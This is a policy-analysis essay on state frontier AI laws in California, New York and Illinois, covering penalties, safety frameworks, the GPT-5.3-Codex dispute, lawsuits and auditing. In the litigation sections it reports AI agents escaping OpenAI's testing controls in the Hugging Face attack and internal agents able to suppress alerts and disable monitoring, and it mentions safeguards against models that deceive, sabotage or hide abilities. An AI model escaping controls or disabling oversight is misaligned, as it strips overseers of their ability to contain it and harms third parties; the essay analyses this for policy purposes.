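Suppose a company runs every test its framework requires and reports that its filter stops 99% of attacks. A month later a universal jailbreak appears, and someone uses the model to cause a disaster. The company owes no penalty under SB 53, because it followed its framework and its claim, though wrong, was honest and reasonable when made. If its report had left out a test in which the filter stopped only 80% of attacks, the report would probably have been misleading, and the company could owe a penalty even if no disaster followed.

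The penalties are small. For a company just above the $500 million revenue line, $1 million is about 17.5 hours of revenue. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is at least €15 million. The total penalty under SB 53 depends largely on how courts count violations, which the law does not explain. If a company leaves out a promised safeguard for 60 days, courts could count that as one violation or 60.

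A start-up that has trained a frontier model but has little revenue must publish a transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements. Smaller companies like this face no civil penalties, however, because the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), private parties cannot sue for noncompliance, though employees can sue if a developer retaliates against them.

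The Act's whistleblower protection may be its most useful part for detecting breaches, because outsiders cannot see whether a company ran the tests it promised. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

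*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. This overstates the government's power to verify. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the Act gives no agency the power to test a model, and *Trust but Verify* itself concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

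### When a developer cannot exclude a capability

What SB 53 requires of a developer whose tests are inconclusive depends on how the developer worded its framework. These three invented promises concern a model that might help a novice to make a biological weapon:

| Promise in the framework | What the developer owes if it cannot exclude the capability | What the Attorney General would have to prove |
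|---|---|---|
| "If we cannot rule out significant help to novices, outside testers will attack our filter for four weeks before release." | Four weeks of outside testing | Nobody did the testing, or it took only three weeks |
| "If we determine that a model gives novices significant help, we will apply strong safeguards." | Nothing, until it makes that determination | The developer made the determination, and its safeguards were not strong |
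| "We apply mitigations where appropriate." | Whatever it considers appropriate | The developer did not follow even its own view of what was appropriate |

When Anthropic could not rule out the danger from Claude Opus 4, its policy worked like the promise in the top row. If SB 53 had been in force, a company with that policy would have been legally required to apply the protections, even though nobody had shown the model to be dangerous. The Act's main contribution to addressing the problem of saturated tests is that it can make a voluntary precaution binding.

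But a developer that makes precise promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague promises, even if its model is safer. A company lawyer would probably prefer the bottom row of the table, and the Act does not prevent a company from switching to it as long as the company publishes the change with a justification.

Some outside pressures discourage vague frameworks. If a signatory of the EU Code publishes the same framework in California, including its measurable tiers, it can be penalized there too for breaking those commitments. Competitors, journalists and insurers can also compare frameworks. But none of these pressures sets a minimum standard, and a company that had not signed the Code could publish a much looser framework.

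### The limit SB 1047 would have set

California nearly enacted a limit on risk in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed exactly a year before he signed SB 53. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such harms.

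The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. These penalties applied if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum for a first violation was $10 million. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction. SB 53 provides that remedy only to employees, under its whistleblower rules.

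Under SB 1047, even the developer with the vaguest promise in the table could not have defended itself by pointing to its wording, because a court would have asked whether the risk was unreasonable. But the Attorney General would have had to prove that it was, which is difficult when tests are inconclusive. If neither side can show whether a model would help a novice, the side with the burden of proof tends to lose. The bill also gave no figure for an unreasonable risk, so a developer might have learned the limit only when a court found that it had exceeded it.

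Newsom objected that an earlier bill, SB 1047, selected models by size and cost, and so could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models that were just as dangerous. SB 53, which followed a report by experts he had convened, also selects models by size.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software released on 5 February 2026. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology, as it had other recent models. It also applied the "High" rating in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution.

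At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for extra safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the system card. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" such autonomy on proxy tests and that its own experts had confirmed the result. But it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

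If OpenAI's reading is right, the dispute depends on whether the company had enough evidence that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI assumed that the model had dangerous cyber skills because it could not exclude them. It could not definitively measure autonomy either, but it relied on proxy tests to conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary. If it had assumed autonomy too, the model would have needed the safeguards even on OpenAI's reading. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks without help.

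That is a good criticism of OpenAI's evidence, but it establishes a violation only if the framework required precaution about autonomy as well. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the framework's wording was unambiguous. If he is right, OpenAI would lose without anyone having to measure autonomy.

A court would have to decide what the framework meant. SB 53 requires courts to interpret the Act liberally in line with its purposes, but it gives no rule for interpreting a company's framework. Judges often read an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, which would favour the Attorney General, but they are also reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI.

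If OpenAI's reading was wrong but reasonable, the good-faith exception would probably cover its public claim to have complied, but the missing safeguards would still breach the framework. If the clarification in the system card materially changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish the modified version and a justification by 7 March.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026 it had apparently taken no public action on the allegation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. The episode suggests that a developer can benefit from wording its commitments unclearly, since OpenAI would have had less to argue about if its promise had been clear.

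### Suing OpenAI under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one under the law of public nuisance. Neither is a claim for SB 53's own penalties. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. SB 53 also expressly preserves remedies under other laws.

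The older laws suit the case better than SB 53 in several ways. The Hugging Face attack fits SB 53's list of critical safety incidents poorly, because nobody reported deaths or injuries and the damage was probably far below $1 billion. The agents subverted OpenAI's controls, but breaking out through a software flaw is not obviously deception, which the list's fourth category requires. A later discovery fits that category more closely. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If this materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. The office's first annual, anonymised account of incidents is due from January 2027.

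CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public with assurances that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping. SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements, but only those about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

The nuisance claim goes further than SB 53 because California is asking a court to weigh the risk. The state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its value to society. If the court agrees, it will have decided that a risk was unacceptable, which the Legislature avoided doing in SB 53. However, the decision would come only after an incident and would cover only one company's conduct.

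California is seeking injunctions, repayment of profits, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI has reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted one violation for each person misled by a statement, and a million people were misled, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. An injunction requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models could matter more than either penalty.

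OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. This does not answer the charge of misleading the public, though it may be a fair complaint about how Bonta chose his target. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported them. The investigation had already been slow, and Bonta's office says that OpenAI has still not answered its detailed questions. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates Bonta's subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK dates it to October.

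Four advocacy groups filed a broader suit a few days before Bonta's. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and claims that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from their models. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for advocacy groups.

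Much of the complaint's introduction consists of the companies' own warnings. It cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Plaintiffs could likewise cite a precautionary classification as an admission that the company knew of a danger. This gives developers a reason to say less about dangerous capabilities they cannot exclude, although SB 53's ban on misleading statements limits how much they can leave out.

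### OpenAI's proposed amendment

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the Act. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the Act to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger measures to stop models from circumventing a developer's internal security. These changes would cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack even if they caused neither deaths nor $1 billion in damage.

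Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, described OpenAI's request as a reversal because the company had opposed the law. Engadget dates that opposition to 2024, but the bill before the Legislature that year was SB 1047. OpenAI made the request about a week before the 2026 legislative session ended, which left almost no time to pass an amendment. In November, Ziosi and her co-authors still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among California's needs, so the reporting gap probably remained.

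OpenAI's proposal would add duties to monitor and secure models, but it would not limit the risk a developer may accept. The Act's own update procedure would not add such a limit either. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to recommend what those developers should have to prove.

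## New York's RAISE Act: a ban on unreasonable risk that was removed

New York's Legislature passed the kind of limit that California's governor had vetoed. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the ban. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of its duties match those in SB 53, but it also creates an office that can require developers to report more than the Act lists.

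### What the ban would have required

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

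Before deploying a model, a large developer had to publish a safety protocol that described how it tested for unreasonable risk. It also had to implement "appropriate safeguards" against that risk and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. A company's own use of a model counted as deployment, except when the use was for development or evaluation.

A developer that could not exclude a dangerous capability could still have released its model under the ban. The ban concerned the risk that deployment would create, so the developer could have argued that its safeguards made this risk reasonable. It would not have had to convince an official before release. If the Attorney General had sued, she would have had to prove the breach, as under California's SB 1047.

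The separate duty to implement safeguards might have been easier to enforce. Suppose tests cannot show whether a model would help a novice make a virus, and the company releases it without a filter. The Attorney General might fail to prove that the release created an unreasonable risk, because nobody knows whether the model can provide that help. But she could argue that having no safeguards cannot be appropriate for a company in this position. The company would reply that it needed safeguards only if there was an unreasonable risk to prevent.

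The bill also limited a developer's responsibility for other people's crimes. If someone used a model to cause harm, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A company that publicly says it cannot rule out its model helping novices make biological weapons can hardly call misuse unforeseeable, but it could say that an attack was never probable. Even a 1-in-1,000 chance of a massacre is well worth preventing, though a massacre at those odds is not probable. On a strict reading, this clause would have left out much of the risk from models that might help terrorists.

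### How large a risk is unreasonable?

Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* pointed out that the bill gave no figure for unreasonable risk. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the Attorney General would have "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. This overstates her power, because she could choose whom to sue but a court would decide the case. Still, developers would have had to guess where the limit was until a court ruled.

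In negligence cases, American judges sometimes decide whether a risk was unreasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of contributing to $1 billion in damage, an expected loss of $1 million. A better filter costs $200,000 a year and halves the risk, saving an expected $500,000, so releasing the model without it looks unreasonable. If the chance is only 0.001%, the same filter saves $5,000, and leaving it out looks sensible. When tests are saturated, experts could easily disagree about the chance by a factor of 100.

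The critics were right that the standard was unclear. A numerical limit on risk, such as 0.01% a year, would have been clearer, but nobody could have shown whether a model met it. The bill could more practically have specified the evidence required, such as how many attacks a developer's safeguards must face and who should carry them out.

Gounardes (2025), the state senator who sponsored the bill, compared powerful AI without basic safeguards to a car with no seatbelts or airbags. The comparison supports requiring safeguards, but car makers have to meet detailed technical standards for seatbelts, and the bill contained nothing similar for AI.

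### The negotiated amendment

Hochul negotiated the changes with lawmakers and, according to the law firm Davis Polk, made their passage a condition of her approval. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She also wanted New York to build on California's law. Her press release, carried in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, called the result a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states.

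The sponsors presented the deal as a victory over the industry. In the same release, Assembly member Alex Bores said that they had defeated last-ditch attempts by "AI oligarchs" to wipe out the bill, and that New York now had the country's strongest AI transparency law. Neither he nor Gounardes mentioned the removed ban in their statements. The Senate passed the amendment 58 to 1, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

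Consistency with California explains the change better than Hochul's complaint about specificity, which explains only part of it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so a developer can write each document once. If specificity had been the only concern, the negotiators could have clarified the limit instead of deleting it. The new requirement that developers describe how they review the "adequacy" of their mitigations is no more specific than the limit was.

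The new text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It differs from the 2025 version in these ways, among others:

| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | No deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Safeguards | Appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | Those in the developer's own framework |
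| Harm covered | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of assessments and results |
| False statements | Forbidden if the developer knows they are false or misleading | Forbidden unless made in good faith and reasonable |
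| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions | Available to the Attorney General | Not provided for |

The amendment made parts of the law stricter. It lowered the number of casualties that counts as catastrophic, and a company can now break the law by making a careless claim as well as by lying.

But the amendment also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. The 2025 text covered the "critical failure" of technical controls, and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if either provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for a model that can help make weapons would probably have qualified, and the Hugging Face attack might have too. The final Act uses California's list, under which a developer need not report a universal jailbreak until it leads to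 harm.

The ban may briefly have been in force. The 2025 text was due to take effect on about 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it, and she did not sign the amendment postponing it until eight days after it was due to take effect.

### What New York adds to California's rules

New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will supervise developers. A new office within the department, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), will implement the Act. From 2028 it must publish an annual report, which can recommend changes to the law. The law firm Jones Walker notes the department's reputation for aggressively enforcing cybersecurity rules. California's Office of Emergency Services, by contrast, mainly receives reports.

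Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a disclosure statement with DIGIT and paid their share of its costs. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other reported information changes. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the statement must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts. DIGIT may prescribe the form and require further information, but the Act does not authorise it to reject a statement because a model is dangerous.

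A developer that does not file can owe $1,000 a day, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in in just over a minute. The Attorney General can also seek the larger penalties, because they apply when a large developer fails to transmit a required document. The Act does not provide for an order to stop operating, but the Attorney General might get one under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which covers repeated illegal acts in business.

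Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so the developer cannot wait to finish a long investigation before reporting. A developer that monitors its models badly still gains time, because it learns of incidents later. New York also copies California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Members of the public can report suspected incidents to DIGIT, which may review them but does not have to.

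Both states require quarterly summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York DIGIT has to agree to it. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each quarter ends.

New York's penalties rise for repeat offenders, so a large developer that broke its own framework three times could owe up to $7 million there, compared with $3 million in California. As in California, smaller frontier developers have some duties but face none of these penalties.

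### Could the office demand evidence that safeguards work?

DIGIT may adopt rules to implement the Act. It may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would facilitate safety and transparency. The Act's non-exhaustive list of examples includes information after an incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and sending frameworks to DIGIT.

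Here is how far that power might extend:

| Possible rule for large developers | Could DIGIT adopt it? |
|---|---|
| Send DIGIT the safety framework | Yes, the Act mentions this |
| Send DIGIT all existing results of attacks on the safeguards, including successful attacks | Probably |
| Report any universal jailbreak within 72 hours | Probably |
| Hire outsiders to attack the safeguards | Doubtful |
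| Show that safeguards stop at least 99% of attacks | Almost certainly not |
| Wait for DIGIT's approval before release | Almost certainly not |

The case for the second and third rules is strong. Frameworks must already describe how a developer uses third parties to assess whether its mitigations work, and the results of those assessments are plainly information about safety. DIGIT's power to "consider" new requirements is better read as including the power to impose them. An agency can consider requirements without a statute's permission, so the narrower reading, which a developer might prefer, would leave the provision with almost no purpose.

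A rule that forced developers to run new tests would be harder to defend, because DIGIT's power concerns reporting and publication. DIGIT could get some of the same effect by requiring each developer to report how many attacks outside testers had made on its safeguards, even if the number was zero. Few companies would want to report zero for a model that they could not show to be incapable of helping with a biological weapon.

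If DIGIT set a pass mark or required approval, it would bring back part of the limit that the Legislature repealed. New York's courts are wary of agencies that settle policy disputes on the Legislature's behalf. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's smoking restrictions, partly because legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on the issue. With the RAISE Act, legislators agreed on a limit and then removed it, so a DIGIT rule restoring part of it would be even harder to defend.

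Confidentiality could also be a problem. The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's freedom of information law but does not mention other documents that DIGIT might demand. A record of how testers defeated a filter would help attackers, so DIGIT would need to be sure that a general exemption covered it.

If DIGIT obtained the test results and found that 20% of attacks had succeeded, the Attorney General could still sue only over a misleading statement or a broken promise, as in California. A company that had reported the 20% honestly and promised no particular result would owe no penalty and could keep selling the model.

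### A state testing centre without special access

New York will also have its own researchers to test AI systems. On 10 November 2026 Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) reports that the centre will bring together 80 experts and use the computers of Empire AI, a research consortium. Its interim directors are the computer scientists Greg Morrisett and Jeannette Wing. The centre will also help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

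Hochul said the stakes were too high to take companies "at their word". But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and the RAISE Act gives it no right of access to models. The centre's researchers could attack the safeguards on a publicly sold product, but they would need the company's cooperation to test a version without safeguards and see what the filter blocks. The Act also lacks the EU Code's protection for evaluators, so a company could close the researchers' accounts for attacking its safeguards.

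### Preparations for January 2027

The registration portal opened on the same day as the centre, and large developers must register by 1 January, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed. Hochul did not announce the office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, until September.

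On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James created a unit to lead enforcement. It was still hiring lawyers ten days later, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). In September, her office had asked workers at AI companies to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. Such reports could expose a false claim about safeguards, but the RAISE Act doesn't protect whistleblowers, so employees would have to rely on other laws for protection.

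By early December, DIGIT had apparently not proposed rules under its power to add reporting requirements, and apparently nobody had challenged the Act in court, although President Trump had set up a task force to contest state AI laws. Hochul may also ask the Legislature for further measures. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that she was open to investigating safeguards such as an AI "kill switch".

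## Independent audits under state law, and what an auditor would check

In California and New York, a developer can owe a penalty for breaking its own safety framework, but officials first have to find out, and an independent auditor could help them do so. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California has passed two laws that regulate AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one.

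An auditor can check whether the developer did what its framework says (a compliance audit) or judge whether the safeguards are good enough for what the model can do (a sufficiency audit). A developer that passes one of these audits can still fail the other.

### A filter that passes only one audit

Suppose a company cannot rule out that its model would help a novice make a virus. In its framework, the company promises that a filter will screen every conversation about biology and that testers will attack the filter 500 times before release. The company will release the model only if the filter stops at least 90% of the attacks. The filter stops 460 of the 500 (92%), and the company releases the model.

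A compliance auditor reads the test records, counts the attacks and confirms that the filter is switched on. The company passes because it did what it had committed to do.

A sufficiency auditor would consider what an attacker could do. If 8% of attacks succeed and each attempt is independent, someone who makes ten attempts gets through at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 57%.

With 50 attempts the figure is about 98%. The company could prevent much of this by closing accounts after a few suspicious questions, but it never promised to do so and doesn't. A patient attacker would probably get past the filter in a day, so the company fails.

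A company can also break its framework even though its safeguards may well be good enough. For example, it might promise four weeks of outside testing but stop after three, when none of 2,000 attacks has succeeded.

Compliance audits are easier than sufficiency audits because the auditor can check the developer against its own promises. A sufficiency audit requires someone to decide how often a safeguard may fail, and neither California nor New York has set such a limit.

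### The audits that California and New York dropped

Amendments to SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to the committee's July analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025). The requirement would have begun in 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Legislators had removed it by 5 September. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a later analysis, lists the removal alongside a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

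The July bill would also have made a developer explain publicly why it was releasing a model if the release would pose a catastrophic risk. The developer would have had to disclose any limitations in the assessments behind its decision. The audit covered only compliance, but these explanations would have helped outsiders judge whether the safeguards were sufficient.

New York dropped its audit requirement earlier in the process. As introduced, the RAISE Act required large developers to hire outside auditors to verify their compliance and to send annual reports to the Attorney General, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). In a joint letter published by the think tank R Street (2025), several organisations objected to the audits and called the bill a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime", although an annual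 check on past conduct would not in itself have delayed a release. Legislators removed the requirement before Governor Hochul negotiated her own changes.

An early text from the New York State Senate also required safety protocols specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. This would have made it harder for a developer to pass an audit by promising almost nothing. Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, returned to the idea of outside verifiers in a later Senate bill. Developers would hire these verifiers to check compliance with their frameworks.

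### The three laws of 2026

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), after the House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Most of the act follows the California and New York laws, and its main addition is the audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the drafters borrowed many of the act's core obligations from those two laws.

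California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. This table compares the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* with the California texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026):

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028, if they are large | No | No |
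| Who picks and pays the auditor? | The developer, which may not tie payment to the result | Not specified. The audited company may pay market rates, but may not tie payment to the result | Not specified. The audited company may pay reasonable fees |
| What access does the auditor get? | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | No right of access | No right of access, but the auditor must report any material gaps |
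| What standard applies? | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices | Methods that the auditor proposes when it applies for state designation | Widely recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist |
| Who sees the result? | The public and state officials, with redactions | Not specified | The audited company |
| What follows a bad result? | Nothing automatic, but the Attorney General can sue over a breach | Nothing under this law | Nothing under this law |

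### What an Illinois auditor would check

Illinois requires a compliance audit, in which the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on safety frameworks. That section requires large developers to follow their frameworks, publish a report with each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

As in California, developers must describe how they review the adequacy of their safeguards. An auditor would therefore check that the review took place as described, but would not have to agree with its conclusion. The company whose filter stops 92% of attacks would pass. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) accurately presents the Act as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, but the auditor verifies only that a developer kept its commitments, even if those commitments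 were weak.

The ban on misleading statements might slightly widen what an auditor checks. If the company had written that its filter "reliably prevents" misuse, the auditor would have to consider whether that was a reasonable claim about a filter that lets through 8% of attacks.

Even an audit that only checks compliance could be valuable. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor with access to internal documents could have checked how OpenAI's staff understood the wording before the release. If the auditor had found a material deviation, they would have had to describe and explain it in the audit report.

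The Act does not mention access to the model itself. Auditors can check most promises from documents, but they would need to test a filter to confirm that it works as described. Developers may also make auditors read sensitive material on company premises and restrict what they copy or write down. This is sensible for a document that contains a working jailbreak, but an auditor without notes will find it harder to defend a critical finding.

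State officials may not see the full audit report either. The developer can redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the Act entitles the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency only to a redacted copy. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports they hold from freedom of information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some.

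Audits may also come late. The Act requires developers to hire an auditor annually but sets no deadline for finishing the work, and it does not link audits to releases. A developer could release a model in January 2028, hire its auditor that December and publish the findings well into 2029, by which time it might have replaced the model.

If the auditor finds a serious breach, the developer does not have to correct it or stop selling the model. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The Attorney General can then sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations, with much better evidence than an outsider could have gathered. But the same maximum applies to a developer that skips the audit, so a company that expected a damaging report might prefer to pay the penalty once and keep the details private.

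### California's rules for auditors

SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", which can be companies, universities or nonprofits. The state's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria by January 2028. The law defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, though the requirement that applicants show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems suggests sufficiency audits.

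The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* shows that, under an earlier version of the bill, a covered audit could also have been an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law omits that phrase. A designated organisation could still offer a sufficiency audit, but it would have to choose its own measure of success.

The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments of AI safety risks. The framework is voluntary, and the law expressly says that no developer has to hire a designated organisation. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. A developer worried about lawsuits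 might therefore choose to pay for an audit.

From January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or carrying out a covered AI audit without registering with the state. Auditors may not assess their own work, and a firm may not assign someone to audit a company where they had material responsibility for the audit's subject in the previous 12 months. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

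The rules are looser for people moving from the auditor to the audited company. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version forbids them to seek or negotiate a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and ask the company for a job days later. Licensed accountants are exempt from AB 1405's independence rules if they follow those of their own profession.

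Under AB 1405, the auditor must give the audited company a detailed report, including any deficiencies and suggested remedies, but neither the auditor nor the company has to publish it or send it to the state. A developer could use a critical report to improve its safeguards without outsiders learning that they had been weak. Confidentiality may encourage developers to commission audits voluntarily, but it does little to help the public learn whether a model is safe.

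California's register may also matter for Illinois audits. An auditor who checks a company's framework for Illinois will often be checking the same document that binds the company under SB 53. California could argue that the audit partly covers compliance with California law, so the auditor must register.

### Enough auditors, and independent ones

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 at a legislative hearing, calling it "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards, according to Citizen Portal. The Chamber's representative warned that a register without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality. The head of the Transparency Coalition supported the bill and compared AI audits to financial audits, which he thought businesses could not function without.

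The comparison with financial audits is a good argument for compliance audits. A financial auditor checks whether the accounts describe the company fairly, and accurate accounts can show a bad year. Investors can respond by selling their shares. Someone at risk from a biological attack has no similar way out, so an accurate account of weak safeguards is less useful to them.

A shortage of auditors is a problem, but probably a temporary one. Few companies have both a model above the computing threshold and more than $500 million in revenue, so a handful of competent audit firms could serve them all. A fixed starting date also gives firms a reason to hire specialists. The California committee thought in 2025 that the industry needed until 2030, while Illinois allowed about 18 months from signature. Illinois asks auditors for "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting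 with experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could meet this by bringing in a few specialists. That would ease the shortage, but the audits might not be very thorough.

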